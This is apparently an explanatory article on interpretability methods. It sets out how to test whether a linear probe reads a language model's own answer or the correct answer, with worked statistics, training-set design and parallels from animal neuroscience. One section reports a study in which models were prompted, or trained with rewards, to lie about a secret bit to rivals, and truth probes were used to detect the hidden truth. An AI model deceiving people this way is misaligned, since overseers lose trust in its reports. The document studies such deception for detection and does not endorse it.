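# Testing whether a probe reads a language model's own answer or the correct one

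## What a probe that predicts an answer may be reading

A probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal activations to find out what information they hold. A probe can often predict which answer a language model will give before the model starts writing it. But the probe may have learned to detect the correct answer rather than the model's choice. Most test questions have a correct answer, and a capable model usually gives it, so both kinds of probe would make the same prediction most of the time.

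Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, gave two language models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, school science questions with four options lettered A to D. Each prompt ended in "Answer: (", so the model's next output was a letter. They trained a probe to predict the correct option from the activations at the line break after the last option, before the word "Answer". The probe was highly accurate in the middle layers of both models, and they concluded that the models commit to an option early and attach a letter to it later. But the paper treats the correct options as if they were the models' outputs. The two are the same when a model answers correctly, and the probe's overall accuracy doesn't show which option it predicts when the model answers incorrectly.

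### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and line breaks. For each token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and it updates that vector through a stack of layers (28 in the Llama model above, 36 in the Qwen one). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, give the update for a transformer, the dominant design for language models. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is

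h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other tokens, and adding it gives h′_ℓ. The MLP term transforms each token's vector separately. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token is a hidden state. Because layers add to this total, information from early layers can persist into late ones. There are many hidden states to choose from. In the model studied in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the last token of a prompt alone has 29, each 2,048 numbers long.

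A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a prediction. For a yes-or-no property, the formula is p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the hidden state, w and b are the probe's weights and offset, and σ maps the sum to a number between 0 and 1. With four options, there are four sets of weights, and the probe predicts the option with the highest sum. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a translation model whose input is either English or French. The researcher feeds it many sentences, records the activations of one layer, labels each record with the language, and adjusts the probe's weights to reduce its errors, leaving the translation model unchanged. This trains the probe to predict whatever the labels record, in this case the input language.

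A probe's score matters only on examples outside its training data. Wong and colleagues trained on 90% of their questions and tested on the rest. For probes that judged options one at a time, they kept all of a question's options together in either the training set or the test set. Researchers also have to choose a layer, and choosing the one that does best on the test questions inflates the result, so many set aside a third group of questions for that choice.

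Many studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly drawn positive case higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC doesn't require a cutoff, and an uneven mix of positive and negative cases doesn't inflate it. If one option in four is correct, a probe that gives every option the same score and labels them all incorrect has an accuracy of 75% but an AUROC of 0.5.

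### Three answers to one question

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) includes a sample question about which Python 3 function converts a string to an integer. The options are (1) float, (2) int, (3) long and (4) str. The correct answer, y\*, is (2), regardless of any model's output. The model's output, y, is the option it gives. If the user adds "I think it's (3)", then (3) is the user's claim, c.

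| Situation | y | y\* | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model is right, user suggests nothing | 2 | 2 | none |
| Model is right, user suggests the right option | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model is wrong, user suggests nothing | 3 | 2 | none |
| User suggests (3), model gives (3) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| User suggests (3), model gives (2) | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| User suggests (4), model gives (3) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

In the top two rows, every answer is (2). A probe trained or tested only on such cases gets the same labels whichever target the researcher intended, so no amount of such data can distinguish the targets. The fourth row shows a sycophantic answer if the model picks (2) when the user doesn't suggest an answer.

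How often the correct answer, y\*, differs from the model's own answer, y, depends on the questions. Park and colleagues trained two probes on the same hidden states, one to predict y\* and one to predict y. Llama 3.1 8B answered 56.7% of their items from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, correctly, so y and y\* differed on 43.3%. The probe trained on correct answers was right on 76.3% of these items and agreed with the model on only 62.1%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the model was right on 85.0% and the probe trained on correct answers on 85.2%, and the two agreed on 98.0%. Since the model was wrong on 15% of the items and the probe disagreed with it on only 2%, the probe must have chosen the model's wrong option on most of the model's errors, even though it was trained to predict correct answers. The training labels alone therefore don't show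 what a probe has learned to read.

### The rival readings

A probe that predicts answers well could be reading the model's decision, the correct answer, a cue in the prompt, the difficulty of the question, or the word the model is about to write.

Most such studies look for the model's decision, a state already in place that settles which answer it will give. The claim to have found one is boldest when the model writes a chain of thought, which is reasoning written before the final answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) read hidden states at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", before any reasoning existed, and predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most of their tasks. Their labels were the models' own answers. Even so, they doubt that the probe finds anything like "my answer is A". They think it picks up general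 concepts such as "implausible", from which the answer follows in context. Such a concept is partly a judgement about the question, so wherever the model judges correctly, it would fit the correct answer about as well as it fits the decision.

A probe may also be reading cues in the prompt. Wong and colleagues also used a task in which the prompt states that an object is white and then asks for its colour. They note that an apparent signal of correctness there may only mark which option had already appeared in the question. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the most informative component behind a probe for positive or negative sentiment was active in 87 of 100 cases, and almost equally active on positive and negative texts, so it seems to have marked the kind of text rather than its sentiment. The user's claim is also a cue, since it is part of the prompt.

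A question's difficulty can help a probe predict whether a model will succeed, because models tend to fail hard questions, but difficulty alone cannot identify which option is the answer. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on mathematics problems before the models had produced any output. The probes' ranking of the problems by difficulty for human students correlated with the true ranking at 0.83 to 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match. For the model's own success rate, the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64. Some of the information about human difficulty is available without looking inside the model, since a predictor using only the words of the problem reached 0.72 to 0.74. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted whether a model's program would pass its tests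 with an AUROC of 0.657, compared with 0.881 for the hidden states. Even the difference between those two scores may partly reflect other properties of the task.

A probe may also be reading the model's next word. At the end of the prompt, the model computes a score for every token it might write by applying a single linear step to the last hidden state, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* points out. A linear probe on that state can simply relearn the step. It would then read the model's own answer correctly, but no earlier than the model's output does. Researchers can apply the same step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word scores highest at each layer.

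To distinguish the letter the model was about to give from the option it had chosen, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters but kept the options in order, without retraining the probe. At the line break after the last option, the middle-layer probe still predicted the position of the chosen option but not its new letter. Near the opening bracket, in late layers, the probe predicted the letter but not the position. Probes trained on the same set of labels had therefore read different things at different places in the prompt.

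### When the probe does the work

All of these readings assume that the hidden state already contains what the probe predicts, but a probe could also compute the answer from inputs that the hidden state contains. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) encountered this problem in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, with sums such as 327+471. Their probes recovered the first digit of the correct total from the hidden state at the equals sign with over 90% accuracy, on a set where half of the model's answers were wrong. Either the hidden state contained the correct digit even when the model wrote a different one, or it contained the two numbers and the probe added them.

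To test whether the probe was doing the addition itself, Sun and colleagues looked for the two numbers in an early layer. At layer 5, a probe with one hidden layer recovered the individual digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct total became readable only in deep layers. They argue that a probe doing the addition should have succeeded as soon as the numbers were available. This is decent evidence but not conclusive, because later layers may rearrange the two numbers into a form that a small classifier can add more easily. Sun and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result.

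The standard safeguards catch only part of this problem. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control in which researchers replace the labels with random ones, which a probe can match only by memorising, and subtract that score from the score on the real labels. Linear probes tend to do well on this measure and more flexible ones badly. But a probe that did the addition itself would pass, because it would do no better than other probes on random labels. A more relevant control here is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, which carries traces of its input but hasn't learned to answer anything. Belinkov reports that probes can extract a good deal even from such a network.

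### Why the target matters

When forecasting a model's output, a probe adds little on questions the model answers correctly, because anyone who can solve the question can already predict the output. The probe is useful when the model is about to give a wrong or unexpected answer, but a probe that reads y\* will fail in exactly those cases. Its average accuracy may still look excellent. If a model is right on nine questions in ten, a probe that reads the correct answer perfectly will match the model's output on nine in ten.

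A probe that reads the correct answer can help detect errors. Sun and colleagues trained one probe on the model's digit and another on the correct digit, and flagged an error whenever the two probes disagreed. Most of their detectors, including ones built this way, were right more than 90% of the time on a set balanced between right and wrong answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues predicted only the chance of success and used it to send each mathematics problem to a suitable model. On one benchmark, this matched their best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Each of these probes suits its intended use, but using one as if it were another causes problems.

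### Present, read and used

Information is present in a hidden state if some procedure can recover it, which is a weak condition. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to models that process both pictures and text, and asked whether a certain object was there. They could predict the colours and materials of background objects the question had not mentioned from the hidden states with near-perfect accuracy. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that probes recover a linguistic property even from models that cannot use it for their task.

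A probe picks out whatever information in the model's activations separated its training labels. The activations can contain both the correct answer and the model's decision, as in the sums, but a given probe may respond to only one of them or to a mixture.

To find out what a model uses, researchers have to alter its activations and see whether its output changes. In patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another; in steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), researchers added the direction of a problem-difficulty probe to a Qwen model's hidden states. The probe's readings at later layers changed as expected, but the length of the model's reasoning did not. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke the activations behind a true-or-false probe into thousands of components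 and ranked them both by their weight in the probe and by the model's sensitivity to them. Twelve components were in the top 100 of both rankings. Deleting shared components flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting components that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

Even if patching a probe's directions has little effect, the model may still be using the signal. Barez and colleagues warn that a model can hold the same information in several places, so blocking one route may change nothing. When Wong and colleagues patched their four-option probe's directions at the line break after the last option, the output hardly changed, though it changed sharply when they patched at the opening bracket. Yet patching a simpler correct-or-incorrect direction at the line breaks after individual options,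 matched by letter, restored 75% to 87% of the original effect in Llama and 38% to 45% in Qwen.

A positive result doesn't settle which answer a probe reads either. Cox and colleagues found that steering along their probe's direction flipped answers more often than equally large pushes in unrelated directions, which is good evidence that the direction affects the output. But they steered on questions the models had first answered correctly, where y and y\* were the same. If the direction represents "implausible", the model may well use it to answer, but this test wouldn't show whether the probe matches the model's answer or the correct one when the model calls a plausible sentence implausible.

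## How to score a probe where the targets differ

A probe's overall match with a model's output combines its scores on two sets of test questions: the agreement set, where the output y matches the correct answer y\*, and the disagreement set, where the model is wrong. Only the disagreement set can show which of the two answers the probe reads, and the probe's score on that set is often hard to tell from the overall figure.

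### Splitting the overall score

Let e be the model's error rate, so the disagreement set is a share e of the questions and the agreement set is the remaining 1 − e. Let a be the fraction of the agreement set on which the probe matches the output, and d the same fraction for the disagreement set. The overall match, A, is the average of the two, weighted by size:

A = (1 − e)a + e·d

A probe that reads the correct answer perfectly matches the model's output on all of the agreement set (a = 1) and none of the disagreement set (d = 0), where every output is wrong. Its overall match rate is 1 − e, the model's accuracy.

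When a study reports only A and e, it is still possible to work out a minimum for d. Rearranging the formula gives d = (A − (1 − e)a)/e, and a cannot exceed 1, so

d ≥ (A − (1 − e))/e

If A is below 1 − e, the right-hand side is negative and the minimum is just zero.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 850 right, and a probe matches 880 of its answers. Then d, the share of the model's wrong answers that the probe matches, is at least (0.88 − 0.85)/0.15, or 20%. Very different probes would fit these figures.

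| | Matches on the 850 correct answers | Matches on the 150 errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe 1 | 850 (100%) | 30 (20%) | 880 |
| Probe 2 | 765 (90%) | 115 (77%) | 880 |

Probe 2 follows the model into most of its mistakes. Probe 1 rarely does, and may be reading the correct answer.

A study that also reports how often the probe itself is right allows a tighter estimate. Let r be the fraction of the disagreement set on which the probe picks y\*. The agreement set contributes equally to the probe's match with y\* and its match with y, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other:

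(match with y\*) − (match with y) = e(r − d)

Park and colleagues trained probes on correct answers. Since r and d cannot add up to more than 1, their ARC-Challenge figures mean that the probe picked the model's wrong option on between 87% and 93% of the errors. On TruthfulQA, the same calculation gives between 12% and 34% for the model's wrong option and between 45% and 66% for the correct one. The same kind of training therefore produced a probe that usually picked the model's wrong option on ARC-Challenge, but picked the correct answer more often than the model's wrong option on TruthfulQA.

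### Yes-or-no questions

With only two options, a probe that doesn't match a wrong output must match the correct answer, so d + r = 1. If a probe is right on 30% of a model's errors, it matches the output on the other 70%.

AUROC reverses in the same way. Swapping the positive and negative labels turns every correctly ordered pair into a wrongly ordered one, so on the errors, a probe with an AUROC of 0.2 against the truth has 0.8 against the output. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) confirmed this in a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. For 751 combinations of experimental run and layer, Jayabahu scored one probe on the rival trials against both the true bit and the answer that the game called for. The two AUROCs always added up to 1, apart from rounding error. A truth probe that scores near zero is an excellent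 probe for the opposite label, and its low score doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth. The result applies to the model's actual output only if the model plays the game as intended. Two of Jayabahu's models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so they lied only about half the time.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors and scored probes only on questions where the trained error differs from the truth. An AUROC of 1 means that the probe follows the truth, and 0 means that it follows the error.

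On a full test set, a reader of the truth can score well against the output. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, works out the AUROC of any predictor that only says yes or no. Here the predictor is y\* and the outcome to predict is y. Let TPR be the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and TNR the share of its "no" answers that are correct. Now draw one question that the model answered "yes" and one that it answered "no". The truth ranks them in the right order with probability TPR × TNR. If the correct answer to both questions is the same, they tie, and a tie counts as half:

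AUROC = TPR·TNR + ½[TPR(1 − TNR) + (1 − TPR)TNR] = (TPR + TNR)/2

If 85% of the model's "yes" answers and 85% of its "no" answers are correct, the AUROC is 0.85. On the errors alone, the TPR, TNR and AUROC are all zero.

Most probes give a graded score, which can raise this figure a great deal. Suppose a probe tracks the correct answer, and on questions the model gets right it scores 0.9 when that answer is "yes" and 0.1 when it is "no". On questions the model gets wrong, which tend to be harder, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4. Measured against the model's output, the probe ranks every pair correctly except those in which both of the model's answers are wrong. If the model's accuracy is again 85%, the probe's AUROC is 1 − 0.15², or about 0.98, on the full test set but 0 on the errors alone. A probe can therefore have a very high AUROC against the model's output on a full test set while reading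 only the correct answer.

### More than two options

When there are more than two options, the probe may pick an option that is neither the model's nor the correct one. In the example above, Probe 1 matched the output on 30 of the 150 errors. If its other 120 predictions were all correct, it reads the correct answer, but if they were spread over the three remaining options, it was probably guessing. A study should therefore report the fractions of predictions that match y, y\*, and neither.

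A probe that guesses at random among K options matches either target 1/K of the time. When the model's output is wrong, a probe that only rules out the correct option and guesses among the rest matches that output 1/(K − 1) of the time, so the baseline for wrong outputs should be this higher rate. With four options, the two rates are 25% and 33%, and only a score above 33% suggests that the probe detects which wrong option the model chose.

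Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, used the stricter baseline in a study of written reasoning. At the token just before a model mentioned a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that candidate (M) and another of the same design to predict the final answer (F), which was correct in every case they analysed. They then corrected each accuracy for its own baseline and took the difference:

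gap = [accuracy for M − 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy for F − 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B on a synthetic puzzle, probe accuracy was 96.6% for the coming mention, against a baseline of 23.4%, and 22.1% for the final answer, against a baseline of 18.6%. After subtracting each baseline, the gap between the two accuracies was 0.70. The same correction works for a model's errors, with the wrong output in place of the coming mention and the correct answer in place of the final answer.

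A baseline of 1/(K − 1) can still be too lenient, because a model's wrong answers are rarely spread evenly. If a model tends to choose option A when it is uncertain, a probe that always predicts A will beat this baseline without using any information about the question. The share of errors in which the model chose its most common wrong letter is therefore a useful extra baseline.

### How precise a score on 150 errors is

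The precision of d depends on the number of errors, which may be small even when the test set is large. The usual 95% interval for a proportion p from n cases is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated benchmarks where they knew the model's true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The formula also gives an interval of zero width when the score is exactly 0% or 100%, which falsely implies certainty. This matters here because a probe that reads the correct answer perfectly scores exactly 0% against the model's output on the errors.

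Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Matches with the output | d | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 150 errors | 0% | 0% to 2.5% |
| 30 of 150 errors | 20% | 14% to 27% |
| 115 of 150 errors | 77% | 69% to 83% |
| 3 of 15 errors | 20% | 7% to 45% |

With 150 errors, Probe 1's 20% is compatible with random guessing among four options (25%) but not with guessing among the three wrong ones (33%). Probe 2's 77% is far above both rates. A 100-question test with the same error rate would give only 15 errors, and a score of 20% would then be compatible with either kind of guessing.

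Other simulations favour Wilson intervals too. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson intervals for 15 yes-or-no scores contained the true value 96% of the time, compared with 69% for the bootstrap, a popular method that repeatedly resamples the data. In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), Wilson's coverage fell as low as 89% only in an extreme case, with 11 observations and a true rate of 95%. According to that paper, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals are about equally reasonable.

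Han and colleagues decided in advance to require at least 150 cases (n), an accuracy in predicting the coming mention at least 15 percentage points above its baseline p₀, and a z-score of at least 3, where z = (accuracy − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n). One of their sets had only 61 cases. The probe predicted the coming mention in 37.7% of them, against a baseline of 21.9%, but they labelled the result underpowered and used a larger set instead.

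All these formulas assume independent errors. Ten sampled answers to one question, or ten rewordings of it, carry less information than ten separate questions. Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for such related samples gives confidence intervals that are too narrow when there is little data.

### What the probe was trained on

The score on the errors also depends on which questions the researchers used for training. There are three common choices.

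| Training data | What the score on errors can answer |
|---|---|
| Only questions the model got right | Which answer does a probe follow if its training favoured neither? |
| All questions, in their natural proportions | Which answer does an ordinarily trained probe follow? |
| Equal numbers of right and wrong outputs | Can a probe learn the intended target when the other one is a poor substitute? |

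If the model got every training question right, a probe for the output and a probe for the correct answer are the same probe. Mallen and colleagues call this training underspecified because it could equally find the correct answer or "what the model will output". Jayabahu calls the problem perfect aliasing and tested its effects on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals on every trial. A probe trained only on ally trials, where the truth and the expected answer are the same, had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials in the final layer, while a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000.

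The second probe shows that the true bit was still recoverable. Separating the labels may not have caused the whole improvement, because that probe also had about twice as many training examples. The main results also come from a single game whose prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy of the prompt.

Two probes trained on agreeing cases can also differ from each other. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts and trained a new probe on the ally trials for each. On rival trials, these probes' AUROCs for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe, trained under a reference prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so the new probes' low scores don't show that the prompts changed how the model represents the truth. Under the prompt where the two kinds of probe differed most, both were perfect on ally trials, but on the same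 rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Jayabahu recommends reporting both kinds. Frozen probes aren't always better. In a version of the game where the model had to work out the bit, they fell as low as 0.282 while newly trained ones reached 1.000.

When researchers train a probe on the natural mix of the model's right and wrong answers, the errors have little influence. If the model is right 85% of the time, a probe meant to predict its output can fit 85% of the training labels by reading the correct answer. The remaining labels provide only a weak training signal to learn anything else, so a low d doesn't show that the model's choice is missing from the hidden state. It is still a guide to how this probe is likely to behave on similar questions.

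Balancing the data by correctness, as Sun and colleagues did with their additions, makes that shortcut much less useful, because the correct answer then matches only half of the model's outputs. A high score is therefore better evidence that the intended target is readable. Overall accuracy on a balanced test set doesn't apply to ordinary use, but putting the set's a and d into the formula above, with the model's natural error rate, gives a rough estimate that does. Even with balanced data, a probe could take another shortcut by detecting both the correct answer and signs that the model will fail, and reversing its prediction when failure looks likely. On yes-or-no questions, doing this from those two signals alone requires a nonlinear probe.

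Some researchers train probes only on trials the model got wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes one such probe, which predicted the correct answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times the chance rate. This is good evidence that the correct answer was recoverable, although the paper notes that selecting errors may change how often each answer is correct. With only two options, this design could not distinguish the targets, because on errors a probe for the correct answer is a probe for the model's output with its sign reversed.

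### Two probes and two targets

A more informative design trains one probe on the model's outputs and another on the correct answers, using the same hidden states and questions, and scores both probes against both targets on the errors. The results might look like this for 150 errors on four-option questions (the numbers are invented):

| | Matches the output y | Matches the correct answer y\* | Neither |
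|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on y | 115 | 20 | 15 |
| Probe trained on y\* | 25 | 105 | 20 |

Here each probe follows its own target, so both answers are readable from the hidden state even when the model is wrong. If the probe trained on y had also matched y\* on about 105 errors, it would have learned the correct answer despite its labels, and we would have no evidence that the model's decision is readable. If the probe trained on y\* had instead matched y on about 115 errors, it would have failed to find the correct answer where the model errs, perhaps because the hidden state doesn't contain it. Park and colleagues' probe on ARC-Challenge fits this second pattern.

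The two probes should differ only in their labels. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained two probes on the same layers of a reasoning model, and the probes ranked two kinds of failure in opposite orders. But the probes also differed in their training schedule, the weight given to each reasoning step, and whether they could use later steps when scoring an earlier one, so Subhnil and colleagues do not attribute the reversal to the labels alone. If *a*, the score on the agreement set, is also low, the probe may have failed to train. One of Han and colleagues' probes didn't train reliably, and they warn against treating such a failure as evidence that the information is absent.

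### Errors are not a random sample

The questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder and more ambiguous. Any signal may be weaker on these, so a low d may only mean that the probe does badly on hard questions. One check is to match each error with a correctly answered question of similar difficulty. If the probe also does badly on the matched questions, difficulty is a plausible explanation.

Difficulty causes a related problem for probes that predict whether an answer will be right. Subhnil and colleagues trained such probes on two Qwen3 models' attempts at 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The models had about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the probes had an AUROC of 0.81 for both. A classifier that used only features of the written text, such as the number of sentences and the position of the final answer, reached 0.78 and 0.77. After the researchers removed the effects of difficulty,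 length and three other variables, the probes' AUROCs fell to 0.73 and 0.72.

Repeated attempts at one problem can also leak information from training to testing. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by attempt, 97.6% of the validation attempts shared a problem with a training attempt. For the smaller model, one of the differences they measured was 0.085 with this split, but 0.037 when they kept each problem on one side. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) keeps each task on one side of the split and also calculates AUROC within tasks. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) points out that a question's difficulty cannot help a probe separate right answers to that question from wrong ones.

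### Wrong answer keys and unreadable outputs

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and a model's measured error rate is 10%. If the model answered every question with a bad key correctly, a fifth of its measured errors would be correct answers. A probe that reads the true answer would match those answers, so it could match up to 20% of the "wrong" outputs without reading the model's choice. The problem grows as models improve, and at a measured error rate of 4%, the same bad keys could account for half of the errors. The errors can be checked by hand, and checking 150 of them takes far less work than checking 1,000 questions.

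Subhnil and colleagues found that they had labeled some correct answers as wrong. In some cases the model had answered "true" or "false" where the answer key had "yes" or "no", and in others the answer to a true-or-false question was a letter in the key. These mistakes affected one of their main measures, the share of wrong attempts that a probe rated at least 50% likely to be correct. They called these attempts misses and reported them separately for different kinds of failure, which they identified by having the model continue each attempt many times from different points.

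For the larger model, correcting the labels lowered the miss rate from 79.7% to 77.9% on attempts that were unrecoverable from the start, and from 81.5% to 80.0% on attempts that became unrecoverable partway through. This makes sense, because some of the "misses" were correct answers that the probe had rightly rated as likely correct. The changes were small, and the probe still missed both kinds of failure far more often than it missed attempts that stayed recoverable to the end.

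The grading program marked an answer as wrong whenever it couldn't parse it. This affected 2,853 attempts in those two groups for the smaller model and 2,994 for the larger one, but removing them didn't change the overall pattern. An unreadable output has no known y to compare with y\*, so counting it as a mismatch artificially lowers d. It is better to leave these cases out and report how many there were.

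A stricter check had a larger effect. Subhnil and colleagues removed every problem whose correct answer was a letter or yes or no, which eliminated 47% of the smaller model's incorrect attempts. They had decided beforehand to ignore any difference below 0.08 between the miss rates of attempts that failed partway and attempts that stayed recoverable. The 95% interval for this difference was 0.012 to 0.064 with all the data and 0.009 to 0.085 after the removal, so they could no longer rule out a difference of 0.08 or more.

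Label mistakes can also distort comparisons with a baseline. In another analysis, Subhnil and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish between problems that were beyond the model from the start and those it lost partway through. Because of the grading defects, 13.6% of the smaller model's supposedly failed attempts and 20.3% of the larger model's were not verified failures. For the larger model, removing the suspect problems increased the classifier's lead over the best predictor that didn't use the model's activations from 0.055 to 0.083 in AUROC. The lead grew because the classifier's AUROC fell from 0.721 to 0.700, while the baseline's fell further, from 0.666 to 0.617. The baseline may have been detecting questions that were prone to grading defects, or the removed problems may have been easier to classify from their wording. The analysis doesn't show which explanation is right.

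### A wrong state or a guess

Even with reliable labels, a wrong prediction by a probe has two possible explanations. The model may hold a wrong answer or state, which the probe reads accurately, or the hidden state may contain nothing relevant, in which case the probe is guessing. The probe's confidence doesn't distinguish between these cases, because a classifier can be confident about inputs that contain no useful information.

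A split-half check can help interpret the probe's errors. The researcher divides the training data into two halves, trains a new probe on each, and compares their predictions on the test cases that the original probe got wrong. The new probes should usually predict the same state if the model represents a definite but wrong one, and should often disagree if it represents no definite state.

One experiment applied this check to Qwen2.5-1.5B as it read transcripts of login sessions in which a third failed attempt locked the account. The original probe often confused "two failures" with "locked", and made its mistakes with 79% to 93% confidence. The two new probes agreed on only 34% of the original probe's mistakes, which suggests that the model kept no readable count and the original probe was guessing, rather than that the model had miscounted.

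Low agreement can also mean that half the data was too little to train on, so it helps to check how often the new probes agree on examples the original probe got right. Two probes guessing evenly among four options would agree 25% of the time by chance. High agreement shows only that both probes found the same stable signal, which could be a cue in the prompt rather than anything the model has worked out.

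## Error trials in animal brains and early language networks

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they ask whether brain activity reflects what an animal perceives or what it is about to do. If a ferret has learned to go left for one sound and right for another, then on correct trials any activity that distinguishes the sounds also distinguishes the responses. The sound determines the correct answer, so it corresponds to y\*, and the animal's choice corresponds to y. Researchers can separate the two only by looking at trials where the animal makes an error.

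A well-trained animal, like an accurate language model, makes few errors, so its choice is harder to distinguish from the correct one. *Learning enhances encoding of time and temporal surprise* (2022) points out that stimulus and choice become more correlated as mice get better at a task. When the researchers gave the rare error trials more weight, their decoders (classifiers trained on brain activity, much like probes) became less accurate for both stimulus and choice, though both stayed above chance. This means some of the original accuracy came from the correlation between the two.

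### Same stimulus or same response

Goard, Pho and colleagues (2016), in *Distinct roles of visual, parietal, and frontal motor cortices*, trained mice to lick a spout after one striped pattern and not after another. The pattern lasted two seconds, and the spout came within reach only after a delay of up to six seconds. A mouse could lick or not lick after either pattern, so each trial had four possible outcomes.

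| | Mouse licks | Mouse doesn't lick |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern that calls for a lick | Hit | Miss |
| Other pattern | False alarm | Correct rejection |

Neurons that encode only the stimulus should behave alike on hits and misses, which have the same stimulus but different responses. Neurons that encode only the choice should behave alike on hits and false alarms, which have the same response but different stimuli. Goard and colleagues measured the correlation for each pair of trial types, using neurons that preferred the pattern calling for a lick.

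| Brain region | Hits and misses | Hits and false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Posterior parietal cortex | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Frontal motor cortex | 0.06 | 0.46 |

Activity in visual cortex mostly followed the stimulus. In the other two regions, the near-zero correlation between hits and misses could mean either that activity followed the mouse's choice or that it was disorganised when the mouse made a mistake. The second explanation is less likely because activity on false alarms, which are also errors, looked much like activity on hits.

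Hits and false alarms both end in a lick, so movement could explain some of the similarity. But on trials with the longest delay, the choice was readable from frontal motor cortex three seconds after the pattern appeared, about five seconds before the spout arrived. Video showed no increase in movement during the delay. Silencing frontal motor cortex during the delay brought performance close to chance. The choice was also readable from parietal cortex during the delay, but silencing that region then had no measurable effect on performance, so, as with probes, a readable signal isn't necessarily one that the animal uses.

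### Signals that reverse before or after the response

The same neurons can encode different things at different moments. Kadohisa, Kusunoki and colleagues (2014), in *Spatial and temporal distribution of visual information coding in lateral prefrontal cortex*, recorded neurons in two monkeys that saw a cue and then a picture. If the picture was the target for that cue, the monkey had to look towards its location after a delay. Otherwise, it had to keep looking at the centre. Two of the pictures swapped roles depending on the cue, so a neuron that distinguished targets from non-targets was not just responding to a particular picture.

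For each such neuron, the researchers calculated an index

(T − N)/(T + N)

where T is its firing rate for the target and N its rate for the picture that would have been the target under the other cue. They did this separately for correct trials and errors. On errors, the monkey treated a target as a non-target or the reverse, so the index should change sign if the neuron follows the monkey's decision and keep its sign if the neuron follows the picture's true status.

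Between 50 and 250 milliseconds after the picture appeared, the indices on correct and error trials were largely unrelated. Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, they had a strong negative correlation, so the late activity reflected the monkeys' decision. The monkeys were not yet allowed to respond, and earlier work had found that neurons of this kind were not active in control tasks with the same eye movement. The neurons may therefore have encoded a mistaken judgement about the picture rather than a planned movement. Kadohisa and colleagues suspect that many of the errors came from failing to use the cue, which is consistent with this interpretation.

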